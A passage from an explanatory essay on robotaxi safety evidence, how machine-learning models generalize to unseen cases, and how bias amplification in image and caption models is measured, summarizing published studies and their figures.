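Waymo's software changes often. The release with the school-bus error was in broad use for about seven weeks before the fix began to replace it, or about 14 million miles at two million miles a week. Driving that far without a death would have shown only that the death rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate. Earlier miles still count as evidence because successive versions have much in common, but the rule of three cannot determine how much they should count,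 and in this case the error came from the part of the software that had changed.

The miles are not independent either. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, as seven of them did on 18 May. If many cars pass the same roadworks on the same evening, the result is closer to one test repeated many times than to many separate tests. Miles driven in dry weather also can't show that the failure rate in floods is low. To show that, a developer has to count encounters with floods, and a fleet may drive tens of millions of miles with very few of them.

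### Fixing failures one at a time

During road testing, developers repair the cause of each failure and continue driving, so the system should improve with every repair. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this process can stall well before the system is acceptably safe. It works when a few faults cause most of the failures, but poorly when there are a very large number of faults that each rarely cause one.

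Two imaginary systems fail equally often, but one has ten faults and the other has 100,000. Each undergoes 10 million miles of testing, and its developer then perfectly repairs every fault that appeared.

| | Ten common faults | 100,000 rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from each fault | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10 billion miles |
| Total failures before repairs | 10 per million miles | 10 per million miles |
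| Faults that appear in testing | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Total failures after repairs | almost certainly 0 | 9.99 per million miles |

Both developers see about 100 failures. The first developer's failures all come from the same ten faults, and repairing those solves the problem. The second developer's come from about 100 different faults, and repairing them all removes only a thousandth of the risk. Halving the second developer's failure rate would take nearly seven billion miles of driving. As with the missing mass, the warning sign is that a large share of failures come from faults seen only once.

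The table assumes that each repair removes a single fault. In practice, a good repair may cover a whole class of situations, including some that no car has met yet. For example, a car that stopped for any water of unknown depth would not need a separate repair for each flooded road. Koopman's argument is therefore strongest against developers who patch each incident narrowly. He recommends that developers try to work out whole classes of unusual situations from the ones they observe, and that vehicles be able to detect when a situation is new and stay safe anyway. The San Antonio car detected the new situation but did not respond to it safely.

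Waymo's record matches neither column exactly. Its cars kept entering closed lanes, which suggests a fairly common fault that the company has had difficulty repairing. But some cars missed signs at a ramp, while others drove between cones. The school-bus violations also had more than one cause: a mistaken prediction in the autumn and a wrong answer from a remote worker in January. An apparently common fault may therefore be several rarer ones, each of which needs its own repair.

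### Safer than people on average

Even so, crash statistics strongly suggest that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's latest figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) explained how Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counted only miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they used crash records matched to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes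 between vehicles at intersections. It did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. But outsiders can check the crash reports, and differences this large would remain even if the human benchmark were moderately wrong. A more serious limitation is that the data end in January 2025, before the software release that caused the school-bus error and before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public. The later 95% figure is not conclusive by itself either, because a crash rate excludes incidents without a crash. Neither the autumn's closed-lane incidents nor the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall caused collisions.

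Suppose human drivers have 1,000 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed lane. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 50, ten of them in closed lanes. The fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes overall but ten times as many in closed lanes. Most people on the road would be much safer with the robotaxis, while road workers could be in more danger. School buses are a less clear example of this gap, since five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus in Austin. California's regulator made a similar distinction when, to protect construction workers, it banned Waymo from freeways, where the incursions had occurred, but not from city streets.

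## How models handle cases they were not trained on

The main reply to the argument that no dataset can cover everything is that a learner does not need to see every case if it finds the rule behind them. For example, a child who has learned column addition can add 48,317 and 90,226 without having seen those two numbers together.

Any learner faces mathematical limits on what it can work out from examples alone. Within those limits, how well a model handles unfamiliar cases depends on the model and its training data.

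### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, seem to rule this reply out. They show that no learner does better than any other on unseen cases when accuracy is averaged over all possible worlds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, found them all bad, and must predict the other two. There are four possible worlds:

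| Seventh kind | Eighth kind | Correct if the learner predicts "bad" twice | Correct if it predicts "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 2 | 0 |
| bad | tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty | bad | 1 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

A model that extends the patterns in its training data to unseen cases does no better than one that predicts the opposite, when results are averaged over every possible set of correct answers for those cases. If each case has two possible answers, every model is right 50% of the time on average, the same as tossing a coin.

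The average gives all four worlds equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If the last two kinds are equally likely to be good or bad whatever the first six were like, tasting the first six reveals nothing about the last two. They conclude more narrowly that no method can learn from data alone in every possible world. Each method needs a built-in assumption, and one can justify the method only relative to that assumption.

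In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that some assumptions fit the real world better than others. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can print "01" a million times, but a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Data picked at random from all possible data would therefore hardly ever compress. Yet for most of the real datasets they tried, the researchers could use trained networks to compress the labels to well below their original size.

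Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about advertising clicks and flight delays into images and trained photo-recognition networks on them, and the networks still learned to predict the right answers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did models of the same design whose parameters were still random.

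This answers the theorem, but it does not guarantee success on any given unfamiliar case. A preference for simple rules helps only when the simple rule is correct. In the bird photographs where every background matched the bird, the rule "a land background means a landbird" was simple and fitted all the examples, but it was wrong.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested it in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), using pictures that vary in two labelled attributes, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute has n values, and each value appears in k of the combinations used for training. If n = 3 and k = 2, for example, a network trains on six of the nine combinations of colour and digit and is tested on the other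 three.

In this basic set-up, networks were almost perfect on new pictures of familiar combinations, but on unseen combinations their accuracy at recognising digits was about 78% lower. That left it at roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The networks probably used colour as a clue to the digit, which would mislead them because the colour in each test picture had never occurred with the correct digit in training. In every dataset, the networks still recognised at least one attribute well, with accuracy falling by 3% to 17%.

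The researchers then varied the amount and the diversity of the data separately. Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations. The test was harsh because each value of one attribute occurred with only one value of the other, so a network could not learn from any number of such pictures whether a label referred to the colour or the digit.

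Training on more of the combinations made a much larger difference. When training included under a tenth of them, networks did no better than chance on the rest. With between a quarter and three quarters, they got 60% to 80% right, and with more than three quarters, they exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

Diversity seems to work by changing how a network represents pictures internally. After diverse training, the numbers representing a red square were close to the sum of one set of numbers for "red" and another for "square". A missing combination then follows by arithmetic:

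blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle.

Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations add up exactly like this, and the values' representations are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier could learn from 20 combinations and get the other 80 right. However, networks trained from scratch developed this structure only after seeing most of the combinations.

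A model can also learn some of the structure from earlier training on other pictures. The researchers tested CLIP and another general image model, DINOv2, with two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on some attributes, but no model was perfect throughout. These models did better than networks trained from scratch and still improved when they saw more combinations. Even very large image collections leave out many combinations. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned web images, but plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur in it.

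A network's design also affects how well it handles unfamiliar cases. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add three handwritten digits, using data in which 9 was the rarest digit. Every test case contained a 9, and most were combinations absent from the training data. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, while one that processed all three images together did significantly worse. The researchers also added handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. The network that processed digits separately could handle two of these characters in the same sum, provided it had memorised its training examples.

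A network that processes digits separately can learn a rare part from a single example, so an estimate of the missing mass that counts whole combinations would overstate the difficulty for it. But processing digits separately is a built-in assumption of the kind that the no-free-lunch theorem shows is necessary. The researchers could build it in because they knew the task was to add separate digits, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of all the parts of a street scene.

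### Predicting which combinations will fail

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) developed a way to work out from a dataset, before training any model, which new cases the data supports. They study pattern matching, which they define as generalizing by swapping pieces of input that have proved interchangeable.

Suppose "Ana's mother", "Ben's aunt" and "Dan's boss" are all the same woman, but the learner doesn't know this. Its training data consist of six facts:

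| | Birthplace | Job | Car | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother | Lima | pilot | Fiat | |
| Ben's aunt | Lima | pilot | | |
| Dan's boss | | | | cat |

"Ana's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same answer in two shared contexts, birthplace and job, and never have different answers. A learner could infer that they are interchangeable and conclude that Ben's aunt drives a Fiat because Ana's mother does. The question about the aunt's car is in the dataset's 2-coverage, the set of inputs a learner can reach from its training examples through swaps supported by at least two shared contexts. It is not in the 3-coverage, because there is no third shared context.

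"Dan's boss" shares no context with the other phrases, so a question about her job is outside the coverage for every value of k. If the data also included the sentence "Dan's boss is a pilot", one shared context would link the phrase to the other two, and the question about her car would be inside the 1-coverage.

Chang and colleagues tested these predictions on an artificial task with the same two-step structure. It used 50 symbols and random rules, so that swapping was the main way to generalize. They trained a network with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on 10,000 examples. The network reached high accuracy sooner on cases with more supporting contexts. On cases outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing at random among the 50 symbols, no matter how long it was trained.

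One supporting context was often too few. With 5,000 training examples, every test case whose individual steps appeared in training had at least one supporting context (1-coverage), but the networks mastered those cases only with about 20,000 examples. That is about a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of those steps, so pattern matching goes well beyond storing answers.

The researchers also proved how the amount of data must grow. For n symbols, leaving aside slowly growing factors, a learner that needs k supporting contexts requires about

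n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

examples. With k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and they measured 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore requires about 4.8 times as many examples, although the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent stayed almost the same when they enlarged the network from 68 million parameters to 1.5 billion.

Writing out intermediate steps, as current reasoning models do, reduced the need for data. On a three-step task, doubling the number of symbols then required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six times (the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76). Writing out steps helped less when one piece of the input affected the answer in two ways. For example, Ana's mother and Ben's aunt may be the same woman, but a suitable birthday present might depend both on who she is and on whether the giver knows her as a mother or an aunt, so the two descriptions are not interchangeable.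 On a task of this type, networks trained for a normal length of time fell short of full accuracy even when the data included nearly every possible combination.

Real tasks usually have more regularities that a learner can use than random rules do. A learner that has learned that order doesn't matter in addition can get 5 + 3 from 3 + 5, and one that reuses the same step in several places has to learn it only once. A learner that can only swap pieces will fail on a case outside the k-coverage, but one that has found such a regularity might still get it right.

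### How much data a rare concept needs

In photographs from the web, the parts themselves are often rare, and Udandarao and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy on a concept rises only with the logarithm of its number of examples:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. The 34 models were ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators, for which a score for visual quality took the place of accuracy.

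The study challenged the common claim that such models do well on "zero-shot" tasks, which involve concepts absent from their training. If accuracy depends so closely on how often a concept appeared in the data, much of their apparent skill with new concepts comes from having seen those concepts in training. The researchers found the same relationship between frequency and accuracy when they used a collection of artificial images. They also built a test of rare concepts, and models trained on much larger collections, including companies' private ones, did markedly worse on it than on ordinary tests.

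*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that how often each of two objects appears on its own in the training data accurately predicts how well CLIP recognises them together. CLIP can therefore recognise common objects together even if the combination is rare. This supports the argument that a dataset does not need to cover every combination, though it still needs many examples of each object.

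Second, how much data a model needs to learn a rare concept depends partly on how developers use the data. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows a model rare concepts more often than they occur in the dataset. The model did better on rare concepts than one trained by a standard method on twice as many samples, and lost almost no accuracy on common ones. It still had low accuracy on some common concepts, so rarity is not the only thing that makes a concept hard to learn. Because the method repeats existing examples, it cannot help with a concept that the dataset lacks.

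### When more data stops helping

Adding examples of familiar tasks can improve a model's results on unfamiliar ones, up to a point. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) introduced a million training examples of visual puzzles. In one, a dot has to move through a maze, pick up a key and reach the door of the same colour. The researchers trained an existing video generator on increasing numbers of these examples, then tested it on new examples of 50 familiar types of puzzle and on 50 unfamiliar types. Scores rose on both and then levelled off. The model remained worse at the unfamiliar types than the familiar ones, and worse than people overall.

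More data can make results worse. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight large datasets in table form, with tasks such as predicting late flights, detecting bank fraud and estimating cooking times. They increased the training data from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million. Most of the tests used data from later periods than the training data. For flights, the training rows came from 2016 to 2022 and the test rows from 2024. As a control, they also tested each model on rows held back from the training period.

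More training data usually improved results both on the period the data came from and on a later test period. But above about a million rows, the two results sometimes moved in opposite directions, depending on the validation data, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation rows came from the same period as the training rows, neural networks that predicted weather, flight delays and cooking times kept improving on that period while getting worse on the test period. When the validation rows came from a later period than the training rows, results on the test period generally improved or held steady. Models built from decision trees had a milder version of the same problem.

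The likely explanation is that a large dataset lets a network learn finer details of the past, some of which no longer apply. The researchers trained 95,700 networks with different sizes and settings, and the results fit this explanation. On the control rows, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On the shifted test rows, networks with about 100,000 parameters were usually as good as much larger ones.

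Rubachev and colleagues also tested a more severe shift. They trained weather models only on rows from late spring and tested them in July, and trained flight models only on rows from the pandemic months of 2020. Networks that used more recent rows for validation generally remained stable or improved as the amount of old data grew, and 5,000 recent validation rows worked about as well as 40,000. The researchers also tested a model that takes a whole table as input and predicts from it without further training. Adding recent rows to the table helped, but the model's predictions still became less accurate as the number of old rows increased.

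The number of rows in a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage. Adding a million rows of spring data still leaves out summer, and a few thousand summer rows can help more if developers use them to choose the model.

### Famous theorems and easy questions

Mathematics offers striking evidence that models can go beyond their training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. It consists of millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann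 hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran their checks and declared full confidence in the result.

Two months earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. That solution was also written out in Lean (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody had found either answer before, so no dataset contained them. These results refute the strong form of the coverage argument, that a model can only return what was in its training data.

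New proofs by AI models are weaker evidence than they may seem that coverage doesn't matter. Mathematicians have published on prime numbers for centuries, so a model's training data can include many relevant techniques even though the proof is missing. Anthropic described an earlier Claude result, the by-product of a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. It is hard to judge from a finished proof how much of the work is recombination. After Claude helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra, in July, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

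Mistakes also matter unusually little in mathematics, because a proof checker rejects failed attempts. A model can fail a thousand times and still produce a theorem, but a robotaxi has to respond correctly on the first attempt every time it approaches a school bus.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this second kind of success. Their test has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, with the same logic but different details. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

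| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all sixteen tries. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of tries would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which may reflect gaps in what it had learned. The other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others, so a missing ability cannot be the whole explanation.

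The consistent failures were often very specific. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, and the models together got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries. They made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. As with school buses, a category of situation can look well covered while one version of it still causes errors.

Mistakes in judging what a picture showed accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle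 whose key condition had changed. Having many examples of the original riddle in the training data probably makes this last mistake more likely.

The scores understate how reliable these models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The results also don't show that people are more consistent, because the researchers had four people try the original question in each family only once, rather than sixteen times. Their answers were correct 90.8% of the time, a lower rate than the five best models achieved on single tries over the whole test.

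Question categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 categories. Among the candidate questions, people made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Testing a model only on cases that seem difficult to people will therefore miss many of its failures.

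## How bias amplification is measured

Dehdashtian and colleagues trace the term "bias amplification" to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of image labelling. The researchers counted how often men and women appeared with various activities and objects in training images, then made the same count in a trained model's predictions. They concluded that the models exaggerated the skews in the data. Later researchers have challenged their measurement method and part of their conclusion.

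### Counting who appears with what

The study used two image collections. In imSitu, each picture has labels for an activity and for the people or things taking part in it, such as the person cooking. The researchers kept 212 activities that people do, with about 60,000 pictures. From MS-COCO (COCO for short), which has labels for objects, they kept 66 objects that often appear with people. They took each person's gender from the words "man" and "woman" in the COCO captions. Their models predicted gender together with the activity or the objects.

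The bias score of an output o, such as cooking, for a group g is the group's share of the images with that output:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c counts images and the sum runs over all groups. The researchers calculated one score, b\*, from the training labels and another, b̃, from the predictions on new images. Mean amplification is

(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)],

where |O| is the number of outputs. The sum includes only pairs in which the group already has more than an equal share in the training data, which means more than half when there are two groups.

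Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images and 16% in the predictions. Women's share therefore rose from 67% to 84%, and cooking adds 0.17 to the sum. The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% for the same result, but those figures are the gaps between women's and men's shares before and after training. The 33% gap matches the men's share in the training images only by coincidence.

On images held back for development, mean amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. It was larger where the training data were more skewed, at 0.072 for activities in which one gender had at least 70% of the images. Some mild skews also grew a lot. For example, men were 40% of the people serving in the training images but 12% in the predictions. Only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any amplification.

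### Forcing the shares to match

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that changes how a program picks its answers without changing the trained model. The model scores every possible answer for an image, and the program normally picks the one with the highest score. The new method also requires that, across the whole set of test images, men's share of the predictions for each activity be within five percentage points of their share in the training data. If too few of the predicted cooks are men, the program lowers the score for "woman cooking" relative to "man cooking" by the same amount in every image. It then picks the answers again and recounts, for up to 100 rounds. The answers change only in images where the two scores were close.

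On the test images, this method cut mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, while accuracy fell by at most 0.13 percentage points. However, 102 activities were still outside the margin, down from 149, and men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The method also needs a large batch of images at once, and it assumes that the new images have the same mix of men and women as the old ones.

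### Three faults in the measure

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the 2017 formula can miss amplification, give it the wrong sign or hide where it comes from.

It can miss amplification because it ignores every group that has less than an equal share. In this example, a model predicts who is doing some task:

| | Doing the task | Not doing it | Model's prediction |
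|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | correct for everyone |
| Group 2 | 10 | 40 | nobody is doing it |
| Group 3 | 20 | 10 | everybody is doing it |

Only group 1 makes up more than a third of the people doing the task, with 40 out of 70. Its share is the same in the predictions, so measured amplification is zero. Yet the predictions lower group 2's rate from 20% to 0% and raise group 3's from 67% to 100%.

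The formula can give the wrong sign when groups differ in size. Suppose a dataset has 90 men, 30 of them painting, and 30 women, 20 of them painting. Women are twice as likely to be painting, but most of the painters are men, so the formula counts painting as a male activity. A model that labels every woman and no man as painting reduces men's share of the painters from 60% to zero. The model has exaggerated the real pattern to an extreme, but its score is −0.6, which would mean a large reduction in bias.

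Men are 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so the dataset associates ovens with women. The model's predictions lowered men's share by another ten percentage points, which strengthened that association, but the formula measured a decrease in bias.

The third fault is that the formula uses only predictions, so it mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. A model could produce this increase by wrongly predicting keyboards in pictures of men, or by wrongly labelling people with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the true labels and found that the model had predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. It had labelled too many people with keyboards as men, so the increase came from errors in predicting gender.

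### Measuring each direction separately

Their replacement gives two scores. One measures how a person's group affects the predicted task, the other how the task affects the predicted group. With A for the group, T for the task and a hat for a prediction, the change for each pair is

group to task: Δ = P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)

task to group: Δ = P(Â | T) − P(A | T).

If the group and the task occur together in the training data more often than expected by chance, meaning P(A, T) > P(A) × P(T), the metric uses Δ unchanged. Otherwise it reverses the sign of Δ, so that lowering an already low rate also counts as amplification. The score is the average of these values over all group-task pairs.

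Suppose 75% of the women in a dataset (30 of 40) and 25% of the men (10 of 40) are painting. A model predicts painting for 90% of the women and 10% of the men. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. For men, it is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, and the sign is flipped to give 0.15 because men are linked with not painting. The group-to-task amplification is the average of the two values, 0.15. On the two examples where the older formula was misleading, the new one gives 0.18 for the example with three groups and 0.33 for the one with 90 men and 30 women.

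The two directions can also change in opposite ways in practice. When Wang and Russakovsky hid the people in COCO pictures, a model had to infer gender from the surroundings, and task-to-group amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049. Group-to-task amplification fell from about 0.001 to −0.005, because the model could no longer see whether the person was a man or a woman. The value from the 2017 formula, which combines the two directions, nearly doubled, showing an increase in bias but not the decrease in one direction.

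Small differences in bias amplification between models may still be noise. The researchers trained three network designs five times each on celebrity faces. The designs ranked in a consistent order by accuracy, but their ranges for amplification overlapped. The researchers also surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading conferences and found that 25 reported results without any margin of error.

### What remains of the 2017 finding

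Wang and Russakovsky also re-examined the original COCO predictions, which Zhao and colleagues had released. Men were 71.2% of the people in the images, but the model had predicted "man" 75.6% of the time. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted one decision threshold, the score at which a person counts as a man, so that the predicted share of men matched the real one. Mean amplification by the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the constraints had only reduced it to 0.021.

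The COCO result came mostly from the model's slight overall tendency to label people as men, which looked like dozens of separate stereotypes getting stronger. Men are the majority for almost 87% of the objects, and the formula gives a higher score for all of these whenever the model labels more people as men, regardless of what else is in the picture.

The skews may have remained despite the corrected figure, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, trained a network on altered images of digits and found a case where one feature's bias score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, while the 2017 formula gave roughly zero. Wang and Russakovsky's COCO model, with corrected thresholds, still had task-to-group amplification of 0.027 ± 0.013, but its group-to-task amplification was indistinguishable from zero.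 The remaining amplification in COCO is therefore mainly an effect of objects on predicted gender, which a developer can remove by not predicting gender.

The result for activities is harder to dismiss. Nobody adjusted the threshold for imSitu in the reanalysis, but a lean towards "man" could not have produced the cooking result, because the model labelled too few cooks as men. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, used the same collection to test whether some amplification could come from forcing the model to choose. A model that gives "woman" a probability of 60% in each of 100 similar pictures will answer "woman" all 100 times if it has to choose. The researchers measured amplification of 0.097 in the model's final answers and 0.032 in the underlying probabilities, so roughly a third of the effect remained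 without a forced choice. This remaining effect appeared in activities skewed towards women as well as in those skewed towards men.

### Skews that the labels do not show

Both formulas so far compare one label at a time with gender, but a dataset can be balanced on every label and still be skewed on combinations of labels. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each occur more often with men, but people unloading things indoors are more often women, typically with laundry or dishes. In another test with digits, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang balanced each feature perfectly between two groups but gave one group 80% of the images with a certain pair of features. That group's share rose to 92% in the predictions, while the single-label measures stayed at zero. Their measure covers every combination and ignores the sign of each change so that opposite changes can't cancel out, but this means it can't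 distinguish a model that reduces bias from one that increases it.

Other skews involve things that nobody labelled. To detect these, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used a second network, trained to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture. Random guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given COCO's true object labels, and 70.5% when given the outputs of a model trained only to recognise objects.

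That comparison understates the difference, because an inaccurate model's mistakes should make gender harder to guess from its predictions. The researchers therefore corrupted the true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model, and the second network then guessed correctly from them only 60.5% of the time. The amplification was the gap between this figure and the network's accuracy on the model's predictions, which was 9.9 percentage points. The gap was still 10.4 points when they used equal numbers of men and women and made each object appear about equally often with both. One possible reason is that images contain things that aren't labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women, a model may use the children as a sign of cooking.

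By this measure, the 2017 constraints did not reduce amplification, which went from 12.9 to 13.2 points. The measure may overstate amplification, though, because the second network received detailed numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Some of the extra clues could come from that difference in format.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined this approach with direction. To measure the effect of group on task, they train one program to guess the true task from the person's group and another to guess the model's predicted task. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are the two programs' success rates, then

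DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D),

which always lies between −1 and 1. In the painting example, the model must be wrong about at least 15% of people. Corrupting 15% of the true labels at random leaves 67.5% of women and 32.5% of men painting, so a program that guesses "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man is right 67.5% of the time. It is right about 90% of the model's predictions, and DPA is (0.90 − 0.675) / (0.90 + 0.675), or about 0.14.

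DPA can detect bias amplification that involves unlabelled objects, which Wang and Russakovsky's measure misses. The researchers took COCO pictures balanced between men and women and gradually hid the people, so that a model had to rely more on the background to predict gender. Wang and Russakovsky's measure stayed at zero because it treats balanced data as having no bias to amplify, while DPA's task-to-group score rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Maps of what the model was using showed that it came to rely on unlabelled objects such as skis and ski poles.

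The two measures can give opposite signs. The researchers also used records of people assessed with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. For a simple model that predicted race from age and criminal history, task-to-group amplification was −0.078 by the older directional measure and +0.063 by DPA. The older measure compares a model with the data, whereas DPA compares the model with an equally inaccurate one whose errors are random. A model that kept the painting rates at exactly 75% and 25% but misclassified 15% of people would score zero on the older measure and about 0.05 on DPA.

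DPA is also a poor fit for hiring data. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, which is 25% of each group. A program that always guesses "rejected" is right 75% of the time, and under DPA that accuracy counts as bias in the dataset. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older directional measure for such data. DPA also gives only one total for each direction, so it cannot show whether the amplified bias involves cooking or gardening.

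### Captions

Counting labels works badly for whole sentences because "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" would be counted the same way. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore hid words that reveal gender, such as "woman" and "his", and trained a program to predict the person's gender from the rest of the caption. By their measure, a model amplifies bias if the program predicts gender more accurately, or with more confidence, from the model's captions than from human ones. All nine captioning models they tested amplified bias in the main analysis, although one showed slightly less bias than the human captions when they changed the software that turns sentences into numbers.

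Equalizer, a method designed to reduce gender errors, had the highest amplification score. It cut the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7%, but raised amplification from 7.2 to 11.8. It seemed to fill in stereotyped details that were not in the picture.

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) extended this approach to measure each direction of bias separately, by hiding either the gender words or the object words. Hirota and colleagues had put a blank in place of any word that people used but the model never did, which makes "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" identical. The newer method substitutes the closest word that the model does use. Its scores for gender also varied 70% to 84% less, on average, when the researchers changed the software used to process the sentences.

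All 13 models tested had lower group-to-task bias than the human captions, and eight had higher task-to-group bias. Those eight were among the ten that were trained on these human captions, so for most of the ten, an object such as a knife affected the predicted gender more than it did in the training data. The drop in group-to-task bias is less certain, because the formula multiplies the guessing program's success by how often the captions mention the object, so a model that names fewer objects will also get a lower score.

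### Why zero amplification does not mean fair

A perfectly accurate model scores zero on the directional measure. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a simple version of the measure: the gap between learners and other pupils in the model's scores, minus the gap in the human scores. For each group, the share of pupils to whom the model gives a high score is

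true share + (wrongly high − wrongly low) / number of pupils.

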